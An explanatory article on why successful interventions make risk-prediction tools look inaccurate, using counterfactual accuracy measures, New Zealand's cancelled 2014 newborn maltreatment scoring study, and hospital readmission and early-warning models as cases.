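# Measuring accuracy when an intervention prevents the predicted outcome

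## Why successful prevention makes a correct prediction look wrong

A predictive risk tool is a statistical model that estimates how likely a bad event is for a particular person or family, so that someone can intervene before it happens. Child-protection agencies use these tools to decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate, schools to find pupils who may drop out, and courts to judge which defendants might miss a hearing if released before trial. The usual way to check a prediction is to wait and compare it with what happened. That works for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, but it works badly for risk tools, which are meant to prompt action that changes the outcome. Measuring their accuracy is therefore a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened had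 people acted differently.

A child-protection tool flags a family when its score is above the threshold for recommending attention. Suppose a caseworker visits a flagged family and arranges childcare and help with the rent, and a year later the family has had no crisis. The help may have averted a crisis, or the family may have been fine without it, in which case the warning was a false alarm. Either way, the case file looks the same and a standard accuracy check counts the warning as an error.

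The preparedness paradox occurs when people prepare well for a disaster, little harm follows, and onlookers conclude that the danger was never serious. For example, programmers repaired a great deal of date-handling code before 1 January 2000. Few systems failed, and some people later called the repairs an overreaction.

### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians write the problem down by giving each person two outcomes. Y0 is what would happen without the intervention, and Y1 is what would happen to the same person with it. Each equals 1 if the bad event occurs and 0 if it does not. Once the agency has acted, only one of the two can happen, and that one is the observed outcome: Y1 for a family that got help, Y0 for a family that did not. For a helped family, Y0 becomes a counterfactual label, which an analyst can estimate but nobody will ever see. (Sometimes the decision even settles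 whether anyone can observe the outcome at all, a situation known as selective labels.)

A tool that guides the decision to help should estimate Y0, but developers usually train and test on observed outcomes. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, point out that observed outcomes show how likely a bad event is under the decisions agencies made in the past, whereas the caseworker needs to know how likely it is under the decision being considered. A model trained on past outcomes will underestimate the risk for the kinds of families that help used to protect, because in the data they look like families who were never in danger.

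Most evaluations of risk tools report one or more of four measures. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the event. Recall is the share of people with the event whom the tool flagged. Moving the threshold for flagging people usually raises one and lowers the other. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. It depends only on the ordering of the scores, not on the threshold. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) gives the example of patients with a predicted risk of 17%, for whom the model is well calibrated if roughly 17% have the event.

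All four measures have a counterfactual version, which replaces the observed outcome with Y0. Counterfactual precision is the share of flagged people who would have the event without intervention. Counterfactual recall is the share of people who were flagged among everyone who would have the event without intervention. The observed and counterfactual versions are equal when nobody intervenes, but they can differ widely when somebody does.

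### One set of records, two worlds

Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 families, and the agency helps all 100 and nobody else. In world A, 60 of the flagged families would have had a crisis without help, and the help prevents 30 of those crises. In world B, 30 of the flagged families would have had a crisis without help, and the help prevents none of these crises. In both worlds, 40 of the 900 unflagged families have a crisis.

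| | Records, both worlds | World A without help | World B without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises among 100 flagged families | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Crises among 900 unflagged families | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Recall | 43% | 60% | 43% |
| AUROC, with the flag as the only score | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

An auditor who finds 30 crises among the flagged families and 40 among the rest cannot tell from the files which world produced these numbers. Reviewing ten times as many families would make the percentages more precise, but they would still be the same in both worlds.

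The two worlds call for opposite decisions. In world A the agency has a good tool and a programme that halves the crisis rate among the families it serves, while in world B it has a mediocre tool and a programme that has no effect. Suppose the tool gave each flagged family a 60% risk, and the records show that 30% of them had a crisis. The tool appears to overstate the risk twofold, and in world B it does. In world A, 60% is the correct risk without the programme, but a developer who retrains the tool on the latest outcomes will teach it to predict 30%. If the agency helps only families above 50%, it will then stop helping these families, and their crisis rate will climb back to 60%.

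The more crises the help prevents, the less accurate the tool appears. If the help in world A had prevented 45 crises instead of 30, measured precision would have fallen to 15% and measured recall to 27%. If it had prevented all 60, both would have been zero.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital model can become "a victim of its own success". For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the prediction is counted as an error. Models paired with the most effective treatments may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy, and clinicians may stop trusting them as a result.

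Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect using a published model built on health records. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention in the data, they assigned one with a set probability. If that patient had suffered the bad event, they erased the event with another set probability. The model's scores never changed, yet its AUROC dropped markedly as the two probabilities approached 1. In a further simulation, once the tool had raised the probability of intervention by 16 percentage points, measured recall had a relative error of about 40% and measured precision about 65%. Because the researchers chose how well the simulated treatment worked, these results show that the distortion can be large but give little indication of its size in any actual hospital. The researchers also show algebraically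 that if a tool changes care only through its flags, the rate of bad events among unflagged people stays what it would have been without the tool. In the example above, 4.4% of unflagged families have a crisis with or without the tool.

Acting on a prediction can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model puts a transplant patient with failing lungs at 9%, the hospital withholds the machine, and the patient dies. The prediction looks right, and the next version of the model, which learns from such deaths, puts the chance at zero. Computer scientists study both effects as performative prediction, a term for any prediction that alters what it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026),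 in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use the example of American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend money on them. The districts want these predictions to fail, which makes them awkward to score.

### Four kinds of family

Since Y0 and Y1 can each be 0 or 1, there are four possible kinds of family, and every family belongs to exactly one.

| Group | Crisis without help (Y0) | Crisis with help (Y1) |
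|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no |
| Preventable | yes | no |
| Harmed by the intervention | no | yes |
| Affected either way | yes | yes |

Some of these names come from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a study of judges deciding whether to detain people before trial. It divides cases into safe, preventable and "risky", where risky people would offend or miss court whatever the judge did. It leaves out the harmed group on the assumption that detention should never cause a crime, since a person in custody has less opportunity to commit one. That assumption is reasonable for detention but less so for milder measures. Imai and colleagues note that a demand for cash bail could push someone into crime through the strain of raising the money. A child-protection investigation could also do harm, for instance if a parent lost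 a job because of it.

Nobody can tell which group a family belongs to, because that would require seeing its outcome both with help and without it. Seeing one outcome narrows the possibilities to two groups. The family in the opening example got help and had no crisis, so it was either safe, and the flag was a false alarm, or preventable, and the flag was correct. In world A, 70 flagged families got help and had no crisis. Of these, 40 were safe and 30 were preventable, so the flag was correct for 30 of the 70. In world B, it was correct for none of the families in this position.

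### What withholding help would show

Suppose the agency randomly withholds help from half of the 100 flagged families. In world A, 30 of the 50 families without help have a crisis (60%), compared with 15 of the 50 with help (30%). In world B, 15 families in each half have a crisis. Because the assignment is random, the unhelped half is a fair sample of all 100 families, and its crisis rate estimates counterfactual precision. The agency can also estimate recall. The unflagged families received no help, so their 40 crises already reflect Y0. In world A, about 60 of the 100 flagged families would have had a crisis without help, so recall is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. The difference in crisis rates between the two halves estimates the treatment effect, the average difference the intervention makes, which is 30 percentage points in world A and zero in world B.

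With only fifty families, a true rate of 60% could easily show up as anything from about 46% to 74%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out world B. The harder objection is moral: half the families flagged as being in danger get no help. Ansari and colleagues raise a similar objection to hospitals hiding a tool's output for randomly chosen patients. Such a hospital would be running a trial that never ends, and once clinicians rely on the tool, going without it may put those patients at risk.

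Without random assignment, an analyst has to rely on flagged families whom caseworkers chose not to help. Those families are rarely typical of all flagged families, since whatever influenced the caseworker may also influence the outcome. Statistical corrections for this confounding depend on the records containing every relevant factor that influenced the caseworker's choice.

The trial does not reveal which families the help saved, or even how many. Call the crisis rate without help r0 and the rate with help r1. The families who have a crisis without help are the preventable ones plus those affected either way. The families who have a crisis with help are the harmed ones plus, again, those affected either way. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the shared group:

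r0 − r1 = share preventable − share harmed

So the trial settles the difference between the two groups and leaves their sizes open. If help never causes a crisis, the harmed share is zero and the preventable share is exactly 60% − 30% = 30%. Without that assumption there are only limits. The preventable share cannot be smaller than r0 − r1. It cannot exceed r0, because every preventable family has a crisis when left alone, and it cannot exceed 1 − r1, because every preventable family comes through when helped. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the resulting bounds, which in this notation read:

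max(0, r0 − r1) ≤ share preventable ≤ min(r0, 1 − r1)

For world A's trial that means anything from 30% to 60%. Each row below would produce the same trial result.

| | Preventable | Harmed | Affected either way | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help never harms | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Help harms some | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Help harms as many as possible | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the help rescues every family that was heading for a crisis but pushes 30 of the other 40 into one. Both the top and bottom rows avert 30 crises on balance, so a budget officer might be indifferent between them, but a family deciding whether to accept the help would not be. Mueller and Pearl make the same point with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%.

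*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) explains that finding the share of people who benefit from an intervention takes strong, untestable assumptions, even with a randomised trial, and describes the belief that a trial measures this share as a common misunderstanding. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data can't determine the share whom a change harms, except in degenerate cases where people's recorded characteristics fix their outcome with certainty under one option or the other.

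Analysts can narrow the limits by using recorded characteristics, as Kallus does. Suppose 50 of the flagged families have an earlier crisis on file, and the trial shows that all such families have another crisis without help but only 40% do with it. Of the other 50, 20% have a crisis whether or not they are helped. The averages across all 100 families are still 60% without help and 30% with it, as in world A. Applying the formula to each group separately gives exactly 30 families whose crises are preventable among those with an earlier crisis, and between 0 and 10 among the others. The range for all 100 families therefore narrows from 30–60% to 30–40%.

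Mueller and Pearl combine trial results with data on people who choose their own treatment. In their invented example, 49% of men survive a disease when a trial assigns them a drug and 21% when it denies them the drug. When men choose for themselves whether to take it, 70% survive. Only 21% would have survived had none taken it, so the drug must have saved at least 49% of men. The trial shows that it can save at most 49%, so exactly 49% benefit. Since the average gain is only 28 points, the drug must kill 21%. Women in the example have nearly the same trial results but make different choices, and the same reasoning shows that the drug harms none of them. The method requires people who are free to choose, which families under investigation seldom are, and who respond to a treatment in the same way whether they pick it or a researcher assigns it.

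### Accuracy, effect and reach

Three questions about any such programme are easy to confuse: whether the prediction was accurate, whether the intervention worked, and whether it reached the people it could help. Accuracy concerns only Y0. Whether the intervention worked depends on the average difference between Y0 and Y1 among the people who received it. Reach depends on where the preventable cases are and whether the tool identifies them.

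A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. If world A's tool were used with world B's useless programme, the records would show the tool's true precision of 60%, but only because the programme had failed.

Accuracy figures often don't show whether treatment can help the people a model flags. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) starts from data in which nobody acted on the alerts. In such data, the number of true positives (flagged people who go on to have the event) is the most events the alerts could prevent. In world A that maximum is 60, and the programme prevents 30. If the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the more accurate model also prevents more events. With a treatment that works half the time, a model with 100 true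 positives prevents 50 events and one with 80 prevents 40. The paper then considers treatments that don't cut everyone's risk by the same proportion. Two models each catch 100 patients who would have the event and miss 100, so their recall is identical. One finds mostly patients whom treatment can still save, while the other is nearly useless because it finds mostly patients who are too ill to respond.

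Whether risk and benefit go together depends on the problem. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) retell a parable about this in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a rain forecast, because everyone knows what an umbrella does and carrying it doesn't affect the weather. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know what the drug will do for this patient. Many social programmes assume, without checking, that a prediction is enough. Liu and colleagues cite an American scheme that scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on it, and sent those with high scores to compulsory job services. Researchers improved the predictions and found that predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

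Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a link between risk and benefit in five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, an American job-training programme, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but individual gains varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by their estimated benefit did much better than choosing them by risk, provided the estimates were good. The data from most of the trials were too limited to produce good estimates, so the researchers had to simulate them by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance.

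That partly explains why agencies still rank people by risk, which they can estimate from old records without an experiment. There is also a moral case for ranking this way. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may be right to put the worst-off first even when others would gain more, though they want it to argue for that choice openly. Child-protection agencies have a duty to respond whenever a child may be in danger, so Coston and colleagues treat identifying the riskiest cases as the standard of practice there.

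Even the coin toss doesn't fully answer the question about reach. In the example, the agency tossed it only for flagged families, so none of the 900 unflagged families had any chance of getting help. This violates a condition statisticians call overlap, which requires that every kind of person under study have some chance of each option. Forty crises happened among those 900 families, and nobody can tell from the data whether help would have prevented any of them. To find out, the agency would have to offer help to some unflagged families.

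## New Zealand's newborn study: scoring children and watching what happens

In silent scoring, an agency calculates a risk score for each person, hides the scores from everyone who makes decisions, lets its staff work as usual and later compares the scores with what happened. Nobody acts on the scores, so they can't prevent the events they predict, which would make correct predictions look like false alarms. The method also takes no services away, unlike the coin toss described earlier. In 2014, officials in New Zealand planned to score a whole year's newborns this way. A minister stopped them, and people argued for months about whether the state may calculate that a child is in danger and then do nothing more than usual.

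### A model built from welfare records

In 2012 the New Zealand government wanted to find children at risk of abuse before anyone had reported a concern, so that local groups of professionals called Children's Teams could offer their families support. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland, built a model for this purpose and described it in *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012). The team linked welfare benefit records with those of Child, Youth and Family, then the state's child-protection service, for 57,986 children whose families had claimed a benefit before the child turned two. These were about a third of all children born in the period, but the team calculated that children from such families made up 83% of those with a finding of maltreatment by age five.

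The model used 132 facts about the child, family and household to predict whether social workers would substantiate abuse or neglect (find clear evidence of it) by age five. Its AUROC was about 0.76 on the 30% of children the team set aside for testing. Of the tenth of children the model scored as highest risk, 48% had substantiated abuse or neglect by age five, compared with about 2% of the tenth it scored as lowest risk. In the ethical review *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, likens this accuracy to that of a routine mammogram.

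The Ministry of Social Development, in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), extended the approach to nearly all newborns and tried it on children born in 2007. A tool that flagged the 5% with the highest scores would have picked out 3,114 of them. By age five, 31% of this group had a substantiated finding of maltreatment (the tool's precision, measured against official records), and 57% had been reported to the authorities at least once. The group contained 32% of all the children with a finding (the tool's recall). Nobody had scored these children when they were born, so, as in a silent test, the scores could not have influenced what happened to them.

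### The plan and the note in the margin

In November 2014, officials sent Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, a briefing on the next steps. According to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case based partly on interviews with Tolley, they asked her only to note their progress.

The study would have scored the roughly 60,000 babies due in 2015 and followed their records for two years, under research exceptions to the Privacy Act and without parents' consent. *Predictive Modelling*, a set of questions and answers from the Ministry of Social Development, gives three aims. Officials wanted to try out the system under nearly live conditions, since records might arrive too late or fail to link up. They also wanted to know whether existing services had already spotted the children the tool flagged, and whether its accuracy on old records would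 hold for new births. For the second aim, according to McLean in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, researchers would have compared the children with high scores with health boards' lists of infants whose parents were candidates for intensive support.

The study would not have changed the services families received, except that an independent safety board could have required intervention in cases of very high risk.

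Tolley wrote "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" beside the description of the study and ordered the work to stop. The ministry had applied to a health and disability ethics committee but withdrew the application before the committee considered it. The public learned of this in July 2015, when the briefing was released with Tolley's handwriting on it.

### Withholding help and failing to add it

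Tolley thought the plan was for officials to withhold services from high-risk children for two years. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin add that the ministry never intended this. Russell Wills, the Children's Commissioner, said in RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) that, as he understood it, officials would not intervene when risks were high, and that no ethics committee in the country would accept this. Ardern, the opposition's spokesperson for children, also described the plan as leaving high-risk newborns without intervention in *Bennett's legacy a test for Tolley* (2015).

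Dare replied in a newspaper column, later reprinted on a website beneath Crampton's *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, a 2023 article that also blames the minister. Dare wrote that the children would have received the same services with or without the study. Officials would have responded to every report of abuse as they always did, while researchers ranked existing records and later looked up the findings. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* gives the same account. Dare was right that the plan would not have taken help away from anyone.

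A narrower objection remains. By the ministry's account, Tolley was concerned that officials would generate scores in real time and then take no action beyond the usual services. That accurately describes the study, apart from its safety board. RNZ reports that officials themselves warned in their briefing that information about a very high-risk child could sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it.

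Vaithianathan, the model's developer, also had great concerns about the "wait-and-watch" approach, and told RNZ that she did not understand it. She expected some of the scored children to come to serious harm, and she didn't know how anyone would then explain that officials had known of the risk since the children were born. She wanted an agency to use the tool and researchers to examine closely whether it reduced abuse.

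### Does knowing create a duty?

The argument for a duty starts from the purpose of a child-protection service, which is to respond when it learns that a child may be in danger. It shouldn't matter much whether it learns this from a neighbour or a computer. Before the calculation, officials can't tell which of 60,000 babies are in the riskiest 5%, so nobody can blame them for failing to visit. Afterwards they have a name and an estimate that this child has about a three in ten chance of a substantiated finding by age five, and they built the tool because they thought such estimates were worth acting on. The child would have been equally badly off without the study, but that is no excuse, just as a passer-by who sees a child struggling in a river can't defend walking on by saying that they would never have noticed on another route.

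A duty to rescue depends on good reason to think that someone needs rescuing, and on some means of doing it. The ministry was short of both. In the 2007 data, 69% of the flagged children had no finding by age five. At that rate, officials who approached all 3,000 families flagged in a year would treat about 2,000 sets of parents as likely abusers with no later finding to support it. An inter-agency working group had also warned that the benefits of Children's Teams were still unknown and that there might be too few services for the children the tool referred. But stopping the study didn't help anybody either. Babies born in 2015 received the same ordinary services they would have received with the study, and the records that would have been used to score them stayed in the same government databases. If ordinary services are too little for children at high risk, they are still too little when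 nobody has identified those children.

Both arguments depend on how much officials could already trust the scores. If the results for 2007 were reliable, officials knew enough to have some duty to the flagged babies, and two more years of watching would have taught them little about accuracy. Vaithianathan made the latter point when she said it wasn't clear what a prospective study could add to a retrospective one. If the results were unreliable, the study was worth doing and the scores were too weak to create much of a duty. The ministry trusted the model enough to plan a large trial but not enough to assume that it would work on new births, which weakens the duty without removing it.

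Officials had avoided this difficulty with school leavers. The ministry already scored those aged 15 to 17 by their risk of going on a benefit within three years, and it encouraged those above a threshold to join a support programme. The first recommendation in Dare's review was likewise that agencies offer intensive preventive help to children identified as high risk, and the review wanted families to be free to refuse. Dare could answer that this was a condition for using the tool, whereas the 2015 study would only have tested it.

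Susan Morton, who leads a study that has followed about 7,000 New Zealand children since before birth, told RNZ about a compromise. When a family seems to be at risk, her team makes sure that key services get involved. This does little harm to a study of how children grow up, but in a test of a risk tool it brings back the problem that silent scoring avoids, because the services may prevent the outcome the tool predicted. The ministry's safety board would have had the same effect on a smaller scale. If it had stepped in for the riskiest 1%, about 600 babies, the newborn study would have lost its evidence on the children the tool rated most at risk but kept it for the other 2,400 in the riskiest 5%.

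The ministry would have done better to save a dated copy of the records at each birth and calculate the scores in 2017. The accuracy figures would have been the same, and no official would have held a warning while there was still time to act on it. The ministry would have lost part of the live rehearsal, though it could have tested how quickly records arrived without scoring anyone. This design should satisfy anyone who thinks that knowing about a risk creates the duty to act on it. People who think the state shouldn't arrange to stay ignorant about children it could identify would still object, but they should have objected to the cancellation too.

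### What two years of watching could have measured

The study would have measured the risk of recorded maltreatment under the services that existed from 2015 to 2017. That risk differs from Y0 if Y0 means the outcome with no help at all, because many health boards were already running schemes for vulnerable pregnant women and Child, Youth and Family would have kept investigating reports. If a midwife had arranged intensive home visits for a flagged family and the visits had prevented abuse, the study would have counted the flag as an error.

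This way of counting is right for some decisions. An official deciding whether to add a Children's Team to a family's other services needs to know how the family would fare with those services alone. The same figures would mislead an official deciding which families could do without the midwife's visits.

Waiting to see what happened to the children would not have revealed undetected abuse. The ministry conceded in its feasibility report that nobody could assess the tool's true accuracy, because much abuse and neglect never comes to light. Suppose that parents maltreat 100 of every 1,000 children, both in families on benefits and in other families, but the authorities detect 60 of those cases in the first group, whom officials see more often, and 20 in the second. A tool that put the risk of abuse at 6% for the first group and 2% for the second would look perfectly calibrated, although the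 true risk in both is 10%. Contributors to Reimagining Social Work, a New Zealand website, call this "visibility bias". They accept that poverty increases the risk of abuse, but think that official figures probably exaggerate the difference.

The 2014 results give some reason to worry. Children whose parents or caregivers received a benefit made up 79% of those with a finding by age two, but 92% of the 3,000 highest scorers. The ministry looked into predicting hospital stays for injuries linked to maltreatment, which would be a useful check because they depend less on who comes to a social worker's notice. It concluded that this was not feasible because such stays are rare and the models performed worse.

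McLean describes the opinions of two reviewers the ministry had commissioned to inform the ethics committee. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the whole project stopped. Pierse saw little value in predicting abuse slightly better when its causes lay in poverty, and called the work largely an "excuse for inaction". Pierse also argued that a tool trained on official findings would at best confirm what the child-protection service already believed, and might draw attention away from families with the means to hide abuse or contest a finding. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, found the protocol "very compelling". Shlonsky thought a score could reduce the bias of individual workers and made a great deal of sense where services were scarce.

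Pierse and Shlonsky disagreed less than their verdicts suggest. Pierse praised the study's scientific design, and Shlonsky wrote that prediction was in vain unless effective services followed it. But the study could not have shown whether any service was effective, because it was not designed to add any services.

### Twenty old cases and a panel of experts

The ministry replaced the study with a test on about 20 anonymised historical cases. It also changed the tool's purpose from finding newborns whom nobody had reported to helping intake social workers decide what to do about children who had been reported. The ministry planned to use eight cases for training and eight for the test, with four in reserve. One group of social workers would see only the case files, while another would also receive the scores and training in how to use them. An expert panel would agree on the best decision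 in each case, and researchers would compare both groups' decisions with the panel's.

Expert consensus is an attractive yardstick because a panel can choose the best decision without knowing how the case turned out, so it doesn't matter if earlier interventions altered the recorded outcomes. But the panel's choice rests on an opinion about Y0, and experts can share a blind spot. If they underrate some kind of danger, a tool that detects it will lead social workers away from the consensus and make their decisions look worse. The ministry itself maintained that research-based tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. If so, it was proposing to judge the tool by a less accurate standard.

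The design also had smaller faults. With eight cases, each case counted for 12.5 percentage points of a social worker's result. The second group got the scores and the training together, so the comparison could not separate their effects. The test could still show whether social workers understood the scores and changed their decisions because of them. The newborn study could not have shown this, because no social worker would have seen a score.

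In December 2014 officials also described to Tolley a possible live version that would keep no list of high-need children. It would gather a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and an intake social worker had asked for them. This largely answers the objection about duty, because a score would exist only when somebody was already deciding what to do about that child.

### After 2015

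New Zealand did not adopt the tool. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the political reaction ended its use there, and that the government turned instead to teams drawn from several ministries. Interest in predictive modelling lasted a little longer. *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (Keddell, 2016) listed it as part of the remit of a review of Child, Youth and Family. Meanwhile, Vaithianathan's team took its methods to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

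New Zealand does not appear to have returned to scoring newborns by 2026, although predictive tools are being discussed again. Information for Practice's *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* introduces an article on whether such tools could help overstretched social workers. The government has focused on the services themselves. The Social Investment Agency's *Report back* (2026), a Cabinet paper, recommends better targeting of early support and a new funding arrangement for Family Start, a home-visiting programme for parents of young children. It rates the evidence on Family Start as high quality, citing consistent benefits across three independent evaluations. In 2014 officials could reasonably say that they didn't know whether the help on offer to a flagged baby would work, but they would find that harder to say today about a family whom Family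 Start could visit.

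## Hospital readmissions in Michigan: testing a predictor on a trial's control group

New Zealand's newborn study would have left services unchanged while researchers waited for outcomes. That is harder in a hospital, where staff respond within hours to a patient who looks ill. Developers therefore build and test hospital risk tools on records that include many patients whom staff have already treated. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which discharged patients would receive a follow-up phone call. They used the patients who were not called to measure how well two risk scores predict readmission without the call.

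### The early warning paradox

Many hospitals use an early warning system, which scores patients on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure and alerts staff when the score is worrying. Developers of machine-learning models often report that, on past records, their model predicts deterioration better than the older system. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The early warning paradox* that this comparison is unfair. Patients whom the older system helped to save appear in the records as people who came to no harm, so a new model trained on those records may mainly identify patients who will deteriorate whatever anyone does and miss the preventable cases.

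The researchers demonstrated the problem with data from King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well age and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) each predicted death within 24 hours on its own. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, while age did far better. But low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat if they act quickly, whereas they can't treat age. A doctor called to a patient with anaemia would therefore be wrong to examine the oldest person on the ward instead.

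The test was deliberately simple, and it can't show how well haemoglobin would have predicted death if nobody had received a transfusion. Haemoglobin's weakness as a predictor may be partly due to something else, such as the many patients with mild, long-standing anaemia. The result therefore illustrates the paradox but doesn't measure its size.

Falling accuracy doesn't prove that a tool is saving lives. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that when clinicians follow a model's recommendations closely, poor measured accuracy could be a sign of success. But two randomised trials cited by Logan Ellis and colleagues show that following an alert doesn't always help the patient. Both tested pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In the first, clinicians gave more of the recommended care, and in the second they stopped more drugs that can harm the kidneys. Neither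 trial found that patients did better. At the non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group.

### A harmful rule that looks accurate

Accuracy can also stay high because the tool is doing harm, as in the earlier ECMO example. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helped most.

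Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people act on it. In their numerical experiments, harmful models of this kind could arise with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with AUROC gains above 0.1.

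A rise in AUROC doesn't always indicate harm. AUROC would also rise if the hospital had previously treated nobody and radiotherapy lengthened the lives of the patients the hospital then selected for it. To interpret the change, an auditor needs to know who received treatment before the hospital adopted the model. Even then, the paper's rules for telling harm from benefit hold only in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients.

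A calibration check would reveal the harm from the radiotherapy rule, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. But a model also loses calibration when it leads to better care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after it comes into use only if nobody's treatment changed or the changes did not affect outcomes. They criticise American and European regulators' guidance for concentrating on predictive performance after a tool goes into use. They would prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

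### Retraining on treated patients

When a model's measured accuracy falls, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer records. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls it an outcome feedback loop when a decision has changed the outcomes in those records. As with the families in world A, the retrained model learns the risk that remains after help, so it rates the next similar patient as low-risk and nobody gets an alert.

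Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the event and measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. After one round of retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, depending on how well the simulated treatments worked and how often clinicians followed the model.

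Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. The model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a kidney-injury model had come into use, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. These figures come from simulated treatments, so they don't measure how much damage retraining does in a real hospital.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. For the flagged families in world A, a model trained on equal numbers of old and new records would learn a risk of 45%. That is closer to the true 60% than the 30% in the new records, but still too low.

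Another obvious fix, adding treatment as an input to the model, can make its predictions worse, as Ansari and colleagues explain. Clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model learns to associate treatment with higher risk and raises the predicted risk of the people whom treatment has made safer. A better model would separate the effect of treatment from the reasons for giving it, which is difficult without an experiment. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals at least to record which patients' care a prediction has influenced, so that later developers know which outcomes to distrust.

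### Testing whether a prediction changes anything

A hospital may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. To test this, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and checking whether outcomes differ between patients labelled high-risk and those labelled low-risk. Because the labels are random, any difference beyond chance comes from what people did in response to them. Comparing patients a model flagged with those it didn't flag wouldn't show this, because a good model picks out people who already differ.

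They also work out roughly how many people the test needs. If the event rates in the two groups are a and b, the minimum number in each group is:

n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other have the event, 46 people per group are enough. Even with that many people, the test would miss a true difference of this size about half the time. The required number grows very quickly as the gap narrows. The test also compares only averages, so it detects no difference if predictions help some people and harm equally many others.

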